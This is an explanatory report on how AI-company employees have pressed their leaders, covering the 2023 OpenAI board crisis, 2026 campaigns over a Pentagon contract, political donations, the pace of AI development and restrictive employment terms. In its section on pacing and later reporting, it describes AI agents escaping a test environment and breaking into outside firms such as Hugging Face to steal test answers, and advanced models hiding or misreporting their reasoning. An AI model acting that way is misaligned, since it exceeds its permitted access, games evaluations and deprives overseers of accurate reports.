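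Unvested shares normally discourage people from resigning, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put even vested shares at risk. In this case, the shares gave staff a reason to threaten to leave. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion to $86 billion, depending on the report, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that after Altman's dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing their holdings at zero. Employees who did nothing could therefore lose a lot of money, while Microsoft's offer to hire them limited what they would lose by leaving. The sale went through in February 2024, and the shares have since become worth far more. In May 2026, Sutskever estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk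 v. Altman live updates* (2026), though as a co-founder he is hardly typical.

Google could dismiss 28 protesters in 2024, but OpenAI could not replace 747 of its 770 people. Its management was also unwilling to try. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors could still legally choose a chief executive, but almost nobody at the company would have worked for the one they chose.

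The board had also given staff very little reason to take its side. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. According to an earlier newspaper account, Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the dismissal. He denied this in his deposition, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". In testimony played in court in May 2026, Murati said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Some employees might not have signed if they had heard this from her in 2023. But much of the memo was second-hand, and publishing it in a hurry could have made the board look worse.

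In a Bloomberg Law article republished by Rutgers, Rebecca Kolins Givan, a professor of labour studies, said it was unusual for workers to organize in support of their boss. She compared the OpenAI revolt to one at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, where employees and customers protested for several weeks in 2014 until the company's ousted president got his job back.

Both groups wanted to restore a boss, which is much easier than making a boss change a decision. OpenAI's staff had their executives' support and a demand that four directors could meet in a day. They were also backed by an investor that had put $13 billion into the company and had its own reasons to want Altman back. Staff who oppose a military contract usually face opposition from their own executives, and a rival company is unlikely to spend $25 billion to help them get the contract cancelled.

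### Whether employees signed freely

Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. This is plausible because Altman looked increasingly likely to return, and once nearly everyone had signed, the few who held out would have been conspicuous. But Toner had lost her board seat because of the letter, so she had a motive to doubt that its signatories were sincere.

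There is also good evidence that many of them meant it. Scott wrote to Microsoft colleagues that weekend, before the letter came out, that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Scott was passing on what he had heard, and Microsoft had an interest in the outcome. But Pachocki and others had already quit that Friday, before Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs, and dozens more announced their resignations when the board appointed Shear.

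Employees could want Altman back without trusting him. Sutskever signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to Fortune's (2026) coverage of the trial. Others may have signed out of loyalty, anger at the board, concern for their shares or fear of standing apart. The number of signatures shows how strong the threat was, but not how many people had each motive.

### What employees gained in law

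The settlement gave staff no seat on the board, no vote and no right to be consulted. Microsoft, by contrast, received a non-voting observer seat on the board (Crouse, 2023, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*), though it gave this up in 2024 under antitrust scrutiny.

Microsoft also had an older and stronger right under its 2019 investment agreement, which required investors' approval for "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. Microsoft had an effective veto because it had put in 85% of the money. This veto evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive, since the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. But a Microsoft executive testified that it still applied to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The employees showed in November 2023 that they could bring down a board, but they obtained no comparable right in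 writing.

In March 2024 the new board adopted governance guidelines and announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Like Microsoft's reporting channel, the hotline gives them only a right to be heard. No board change that OpenAI has announced gives staff a vote or a right to be consulted. By May 2026 the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI had eight members, according to GeekWire. Only Altman also worked for the company, and employees had elected none of the eight.

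Altman's reinstatement has lasted longer than many concessions to staff because the people who could reverse it have not wanted to. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones, but they did so after Altman had proposed the names and discussed them with Microsoft. If a later board fired Altman again, employees would have to organize another threat among about 4,500 people and would probably need another company to offer them jobs.

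### Employee power against a cautious board

The directors of a charity owe their duties to its purposes rather than to investors or staff. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Employees accepted this when they joined by signing an undertaking that the founding charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023). The board was supposed to put that purpose ahead of the company's commercial success. When four directors tried to exercise the board's authority over Altman, employees used their leverage to remove three of them.

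In their letter, the staff accused the directors of saying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something like this, in reply to executives who argued that the board had to bring Altman back because the destruction of OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission. Her position is a defensible view of a charity director's duty, since a charity may serve its purpose better by closing a business than by keeping it open. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these qualified.

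According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

The revolt was not simply a vote against safety, since an employee could reasonably have thought that four directors who would not explain themselves were unfit to oversee the company. Sutskever's account of the process partly supports that view. Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to another Fortune (2023) article, though board members later cited concerns about safety procedures as well as dishonesty.

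The new board had less expertise in AI safety than the old one, whether or not the staff intended this. Toner and McCauley had backgrounds in AI policy and governance, while Taylor and Summers came from business and government. When Nadella was asked in court why none of the directors he had suggested had a safety background, he said he had not thought safety was the challenge. Formal rights for employees would probably not have changed the result, because staff with a veto over the chief executive's dismissal would almost certainly have used it to keep Altman.

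## OpenAI employees' campaigns on military use, political money and the pace of AI

OpenAI's staff gained no formal say in the company's decisions from the 2023 revolt, so they kept relying on letters, meetings and public criticism. In 2026 they campaigned over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, its president's political donations and the speed at which AI companies train stronger models. Management changed the contract within days, and the president stopped donating, at least temporarily. Senior executives signed the same statement on the speed of training as their staff, but their companies kept training stronger models.

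### Anthropic's refusal and the cross-company letter

The campaign over military use began with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its contracts had never included using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and on 26 February Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused.

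Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance. The law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to control them.

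According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply-chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. President Trump then ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and the Pentagon applied the label under two rules. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August, a judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

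Anthropic's management made this refusal on its own, not as a concession to staff, although Curi reports that researchers later complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The refusal gave employees elsewhere a definite position to ask their executives to adopt, and it gave those executives a clear idea of what their companies would lose by adopting it.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which called on their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The signatories believed that the Pentagon was using each company's fear of losing work to the others, a strategy that "only works if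 none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor, but if every company refuses, the Pentagon has no alternative supplier and each company loses much less by refusing.

The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company. They verified that signatories were current employees but let them remain anonymous in public. On the evening of 26 February the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Two days later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). That was about 0.3% of Google's workforce and 2% of OpenAI's, whereas 97% of OpenAI employees had threatened to resign in 2023. The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune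 (2026). By then, staff from both companies, acting in a personal capacity, had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

The signatories had asked the companies to stand together, but their own employer, OpenAI, had already been negotiating to replace Anthropic while Anthropic was still in talks. Altman assured staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). However, he had also approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, the day after Anthropic received its ultimatum. Within a day they had outlined a deal that allowed "all lawful use", according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Altman announced the agreement on Friday 27 February.

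### OpenAI's contract and the amendment

OpenAI maintained that it had kept to the red lines. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It published some of the contract's clauses but not the whole document.

Employees publicly questioned the deal. Some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Altman renegotiated the terms with Michael. On 2 March he sent staff the new wording, then posted it publicly. He admitted that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

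| Subject | Terms OpenAI has described | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes" | Anything that the law permits and no other clause forbids |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Cases in which those rules do not require human control |
| Surveillance, original clause | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers |
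| Surveillance, added in March | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially | Data on Americans that the government gathers while watching foreigners, and activities it does not class as surveillance |
| Intelligence agencies | No use by the National Security Agency (NSA) and similar Pentagon agencies without a further agreement | Whether the contract itself contains this assurance |

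The March clause on purchased data was an improvement because it addressed the gap Amodei had described. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, had thought the original language left too many questions open, but publicly supported the new version. Brown added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, and planned to become more involved in the company's policy work.

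Employees can claim only part of the credit. Customers were leaving, outside critics had found the same gap, and journalists spent the weekend publishing leaks about how the deal was made. The Pentagon also gave up little by its own account; an official told Axios that it had never wanted to conduct mass surveillance. These pressures all came within three days, so nobody can say whether employees' complaints alone would have been enough.

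The amendment did not give OpenAI or its employees a say in military operations. At a staff meeting the next day, Altman said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether particular actions were good ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

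### Who can enforce the amended terms

Only OpenAI and the Pentagon are parties to the contract, so employees would almost certainly have no standing to sue over a breach. OpenAI says it "could terminate" the agreement if the government broke the terms, but it doesn't have to, and it would lose a valuable customer by doing so. The two parties can also change the terms by agreement.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so the government could not widen the permitted uses by changing its own policies. If that reading is correct, the contract protects OpenAI against changes the Pentagon makes alone, but a later OpenAI management could still agree to looser terms. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security, has already said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

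OpenAI relies more on technical control than on lawsuits to enforce its limits on military use. The military reaches the models through OpenAI's cloud, so the company can run its own software to detect and block forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work alongside the government. Google, by contrast, has to help adjust its safety settings on request. OpenAI's arrangement should make some violations easier to notice, but management controls the software and decides which employees get those jobs. The few employees who might see a violation would be handling classified information, so they could not simply tell their colleagues.

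The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that several former officials doubted the wording. One who had worked on military AI thought the word "intentional" would excuse almost anything the government could describe as an accident. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, did not believe the contract contained the assurance about the NSA. Carson also co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral source. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Department of Justice, said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract.

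A lawsuit has since made some of the paperwork public but has not settled the dispute. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). One version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely refuse a military request (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A separate document indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version on 6 February, three weeks before it told the public about its red lines.

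OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. The records request covered only final contracts, and nothing released was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI may well be right, but employees who cannot read the final contract cannot check, and they can hardly campaign against a clause they don't know about.

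### Greg Brockman's donations

The next dispute was over political funding from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife, Anna, had pledged $50 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network says it supports federal rules for AI. In 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign for a federal AI law that would override state ones. It later spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and was running for Congress.

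OpenAI employees began complaining in February 2026. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces what followed, using internal messages that Lovely obtained. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's connection to the network. An employee described the meeting to Transformer, which published *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

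Management first responded with a public statement on 1 June, which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed to staff. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman had given in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Some critics were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, pointed out that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

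Staff had asked for clarity about OpenAI's relationship with the network, but the statement left out Lehane's part in creating it. Lehane had advised the network's founders and, according to people in AI policy whom Transformer consulted, had chosen one of its two leaders, which neither OpenAI nor the network denied when asked. In May the head of the network's nonprofit arm had named OpenAI as one of four funders and said that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had paid anything.

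On 11 June Brockman went further and told staff that he and his wife had no plans to give more than the $25 million they had already paid, which was half of their pledge. The network had presumably been counting on the other $25 million. Its main super PAC had raised about $76 million in total by then.

The timing suggests that the employees influenced this decision. Brockman announced it to them ten days after the company's statement and within weeks of the May meeting. But a person familiar with the decision said that Brockman also had his own concerns about the network. Lehane had told a reporter that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", and in the days after the June statement the network's nonprofit arm admitted that a contractor had run anonymous fake accounts on X. Staff complaints may have drawn Brockman's attention to such problems. Pressure from employees probably brought the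 decision forward, but it isn't clear that Brockman would have paid the second $25 million without it.

"No plans" is also weaker than a promise, because it only describes what Brockman intended in June 2026. He can donate his own money again without the consent of OpenAI's board or staff. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so employees would eventually learn of another gift to one, but the nonprofit arm does not have to disclose its donors.

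### Employees' own donations and the state bills

Some OpenAI employees have funded political opposition to the company's president. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July 2026, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had spent four years on safety research, gave $200,000 of it and told Wired that the research might come to nothing without rules that held companies accountable. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates.

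Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised. The $25 million that Brockman held back was more than a hundred times what the seven employees gave, so persuading him to stop giving narrowed the funding gap far more than their own donations did.

An advantage of the donations is that management has no power over them. OpenAI said in its June statement that employees are free to give in a personal capacity, and California law forbids employers to control their workers' political activities. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, took the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff feel able to oppose their leaders openly. But donating is an option mainly for people with money to spare, and it influences legislators rather than the company.

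OpenAI's position on legislation changed in the same months. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, which disappointed some staff. Within weeks it dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. It later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment. Staff claim some of the credit for these changes, but a company spokesperson quoted by Curi said "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology".

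Employees, the reasons the company gave and outside politics may each explain part of the change. Leading the Future is a rough comparison, because it had no dissenting researchers to keep happy. It moved in the same direction at about the same time, endorsing New York's safety law, and its nonprofit arm endorsed Illinois's SB 315, though only after the bill had passed. This suggests that the politics of AI had changed for the whole industry, but the network may also have been following OpenAI, whose president was one of its largest donors.

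A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI on policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is weak evidence of what persuaded the executives, because someone who disliked the new positions had a reason to blame the staff for them.

If employees did help persuade OpenAI to endorse SB 315, the effect could outlast their leverage. A company can withdraw its support for a bill, but once a state has enacted the bill, the company has to persuade legislators to repeal it or a court to strike it down. No one knows how much OpenAI's endorsement contributed to the passage of SB 315.

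### *Pacing the Frontier*

The third campaign was about the pace of AI development. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had been trying to steal the answers to a test. A week later, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that could soon automate AI research. The signatories warned that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

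The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival company or country has slowed down. They did not ask any company to slow down at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to make one possible (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

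An early version of the petition's page listed 1,171 signatories, and more than 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication. They included many of the industry's leaders: Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and senior figures at Google. Altman said publicly that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI development in June.

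OpenAI's own chief scientist signed this statement, so managers there had no reason to treat each signature as a warning that an employee objected to their decision and might leave over it. Google's managers could read the 2018 Maven petition that way. Signing this statement carried little risk, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of how strongly people felt. The request was also addressed to the government, so no company had to change anything to satisfy it.

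Management's support also helped because officials are more likely to listen to company leaders than to a few hundred engineers, and because employees could sign without worrying about their jobs. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that coordination might be necessary. If the request eventually produced binding rules for every company, they would be harder to reverse than anything staff could get from a single employer.

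But executives also had their own reasons to support the request. A limit that applies to everybody removes the commercial disadvantage of being cautious, and until such a limit exists, a company can say that acting alone would be pointless. Some signatories clearly wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Schulman wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. These employees gained far more powerful allies by signing a text that their executives could also accept, but they gave up the chance to demand anything of those executives.

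### What the companies did afterwards

The companies have since taken some precautions. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face incident, restricted access to the more capable of the two models involved, and later adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing across the industry, and Pachocki later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

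None of this led to a lasting slowdown. Trump dismissed calls for one as a "HOAX". Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, points out that the companies did not need government approval to slow their own work but kept training increasingly powerful systems. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism.

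By November the disagreement had sharpened. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, which is much more than the July statement had asked for.

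Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. All of these sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news report, but it is a tiny part of a workforce of thousands, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but it cannot show how many employees would support a halt or resign to get one.

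Both companies responded to the concerns. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's new safety requirements. The employees complained that their executives' actions fell short of the executives' public warnings. In July, they had asked the government for help with that problem instead of asking their employers for a right to intervene.

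Amodei made the firmest promise after Anthropic's shares began trading in November. He wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not yield to business or political pressure. The commitment is voluntary. Amodei did not say how confident the company must be before it goes ahead, and he gave employees who disagree with its judgement no power to delay a training run.

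## Confidentiality terms and dismissals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Employees who cannot delay a training run can still warn outsiders about it, unless their contracts forbid it. A confidentiality agreement would bar a researcher from publishing the results of an internal safety test, and a non-disparagement clause would bar the researcher from calling the company reckless, even if the evidence were already public. OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement clauses in 2024 after a journalist exposed them, and Google partly gave up its own in 2026. Neither company relaxed its rules on confidential information, and OpenAI cited such rules when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

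### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested shares.

Employees normally keep vested shares when they resign. OpenAI's equity documents, however, required anyone who left to sign a general release, which is a promise not to sue over past events, within 60 days. Otherwise the value of their vested equity would fall to zero. The release OpenAI supplied also contained the non-disparagement clause, so the company could threaten to take vested equity from anyone who refused the clause. Employees could accept the equity when they joined and not see the clause until they left, and Vox reported that some had only a week to decide whether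 to sign.

The equity documents also let OpenAI choose who could take part in its share sales. The company was private, so these sales were almost the only way to turn the shares into cash. Former employees who had kept their shares could still worry that OpenAI would never let them sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. The New York Times reported that he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he was free to talk about the terms. Most people in his position would probably have signed to keep the money, and the terms would then have barred them from explaining their silence.

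OpenAI reversed its position within a week. Altman wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless those were mutual, but not from their confidentiality obligations. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. In June, CNBC reported that former employees would be able to sell shares on the same terms as current ones.

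The press exposure was the immediate cause, but it came at a bad time for OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, had just resigned, and Leike had publicly accused the company of neglecting safety.

OpenAI's release of former employees from the clause is probably binding. Under California's Civil Code, a written release ends an obligation even if the person released gives nothing in return. If California law governs the agreements, OpenAI could not easily revive the clause against people it has released. The assurance about vested shares is a written promise to particular people, and anyone who spoke out relying on it would have a good argument in court. The change to the standard exit papers, however, is a voluntary commitment. OpenAI could restore the clause and offer future leavers money to sign it, within legal limits.

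### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter about the risks of speaking out. According to Silicon Republic, they argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They also considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated.

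The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
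4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because it would sometimes protect an employee who had published confidential information. But the signatories agreed that employees should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should use it first. Until then, the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

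*Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* reports OpenAI's reply that "rigorous debate is crucial", which did not commit the company to any of the four requests. OpenAI had already mostly met the first through its letters to former staff. The anonymous hotline it had announced in March 2024 partly meets the second, but calls go to the company, and no independent organization is involved. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, which covers some of the third. The company can rewrite the policy and close the hotline without asking its employees.

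Anthropic put part of the first principle into the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let people disclose any such clause they had signed. A few months earlier, it had admitted that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The policy also provided an anonymous internal channel for reporting breaches. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company has revised it several times. This makes the policy somewhat harder to change than if the chief executive could amend it alone, but employees have no vote on changes.

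Google declined the New York Times's request for comment on the letter. It cannot have adopted the first principle for all its staff, because in 2026 employees of its AI laboratory in Britain found lifetime bans on criticism in their contracts. None of the three companies appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which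 the statement *Pacing the Frontier* adopted. The three researchers say 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), but it did not publish the details.

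On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's safety oversight bodies. They answered both what managers had told them and rumours circulating among staff.

| Allegation or rumour | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
| They leaked details of a less easily monitored model design to The Information, a technology news site | None of them was the source, and the article harmed their own efforts to agree limits on such designs |
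| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | It was his job, and he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies "as they then stood", while the company was still developing them |
| Balesni shared sensitive material in talks with other companies about keeping AI systems possible to monitor | He consulted his managers, board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
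| Wang read an executive's email | She had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked for her access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| They shared a memo written for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake |

The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI said at the time. Korbak says a manager told him in person, but not in writing, that the company was dismissing him over his communication with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it answered Forlini. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

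OpenAI's silence about the details fits either account. If it had found a real breach, it might be unable to describe it without revealing more of the same information. If it was looking for a pretext, it would also have reason to stay vague. The researchers' denials are detailed, but the researchers are defending their own conduct, and the messages that might confirm or refute their denials are not public. No court, regulator or outside investigator appears to have made a finding since.

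The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had made that commitment on 12 September, promising independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The researchers also urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not to proceed with developments that would reduce that ability further. Finally, they asked it to reaffirm its culture of open discussion and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

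### When the rules on outside contacts are unwritten

The last of these recommendations addresses a problem that exists whichever side is right. Korbak and colleagues say they followed the company's working norms, but a norm gives an employee little protection if a written policy contradicts it.

Suppose an engineer regularly sends test logs to an outside evaluator. Her manager knows and approves, and her colleagues do the same. The company's written policy requires the legal department's approval to share internal data, but for two years nobody asks for it. Then the company has a leak, a new executive takes over security, and the legal department reviews everyone's messages. The engineer has broken the written rule dozens of times, and her manager may have changed jobs or may remember only a general conversation.

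The company might dismiss the evaluator because it sincerely believes she broke its rules. It might also dismiss her because an executive disliked her findings, while overlooking the same breach by everyone else. An outsider could not easily tell these cases apart, and under at-will employment the company usually doesn't have to prove that she broke the rule.

This risk is greatest during an emergency such as the Hugging Face investigation, when employees have to share information quickly and nobody has yet written suitable rules. It also affects employees who have done nothing questionable, because those who are unsure what they may share will probably share much less than they are allowed to. An evaluator may then get shorter answers and hear about fewer problems. The three researchers say their dismissals have already made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible but hard to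 check, because frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

The dispute at Google DeepMind began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to ignore this. Liguori had worked on energy and sustainability, and came to believe that this work helped Google look ethical, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). She encouraged others to speak too, arguing that employees are less restricted than they think.

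Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the terms to George Orwell's *1984*. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from a Washington Post article of 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post's reporters reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who remained anonymous because they feared retaliation. Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause covers.

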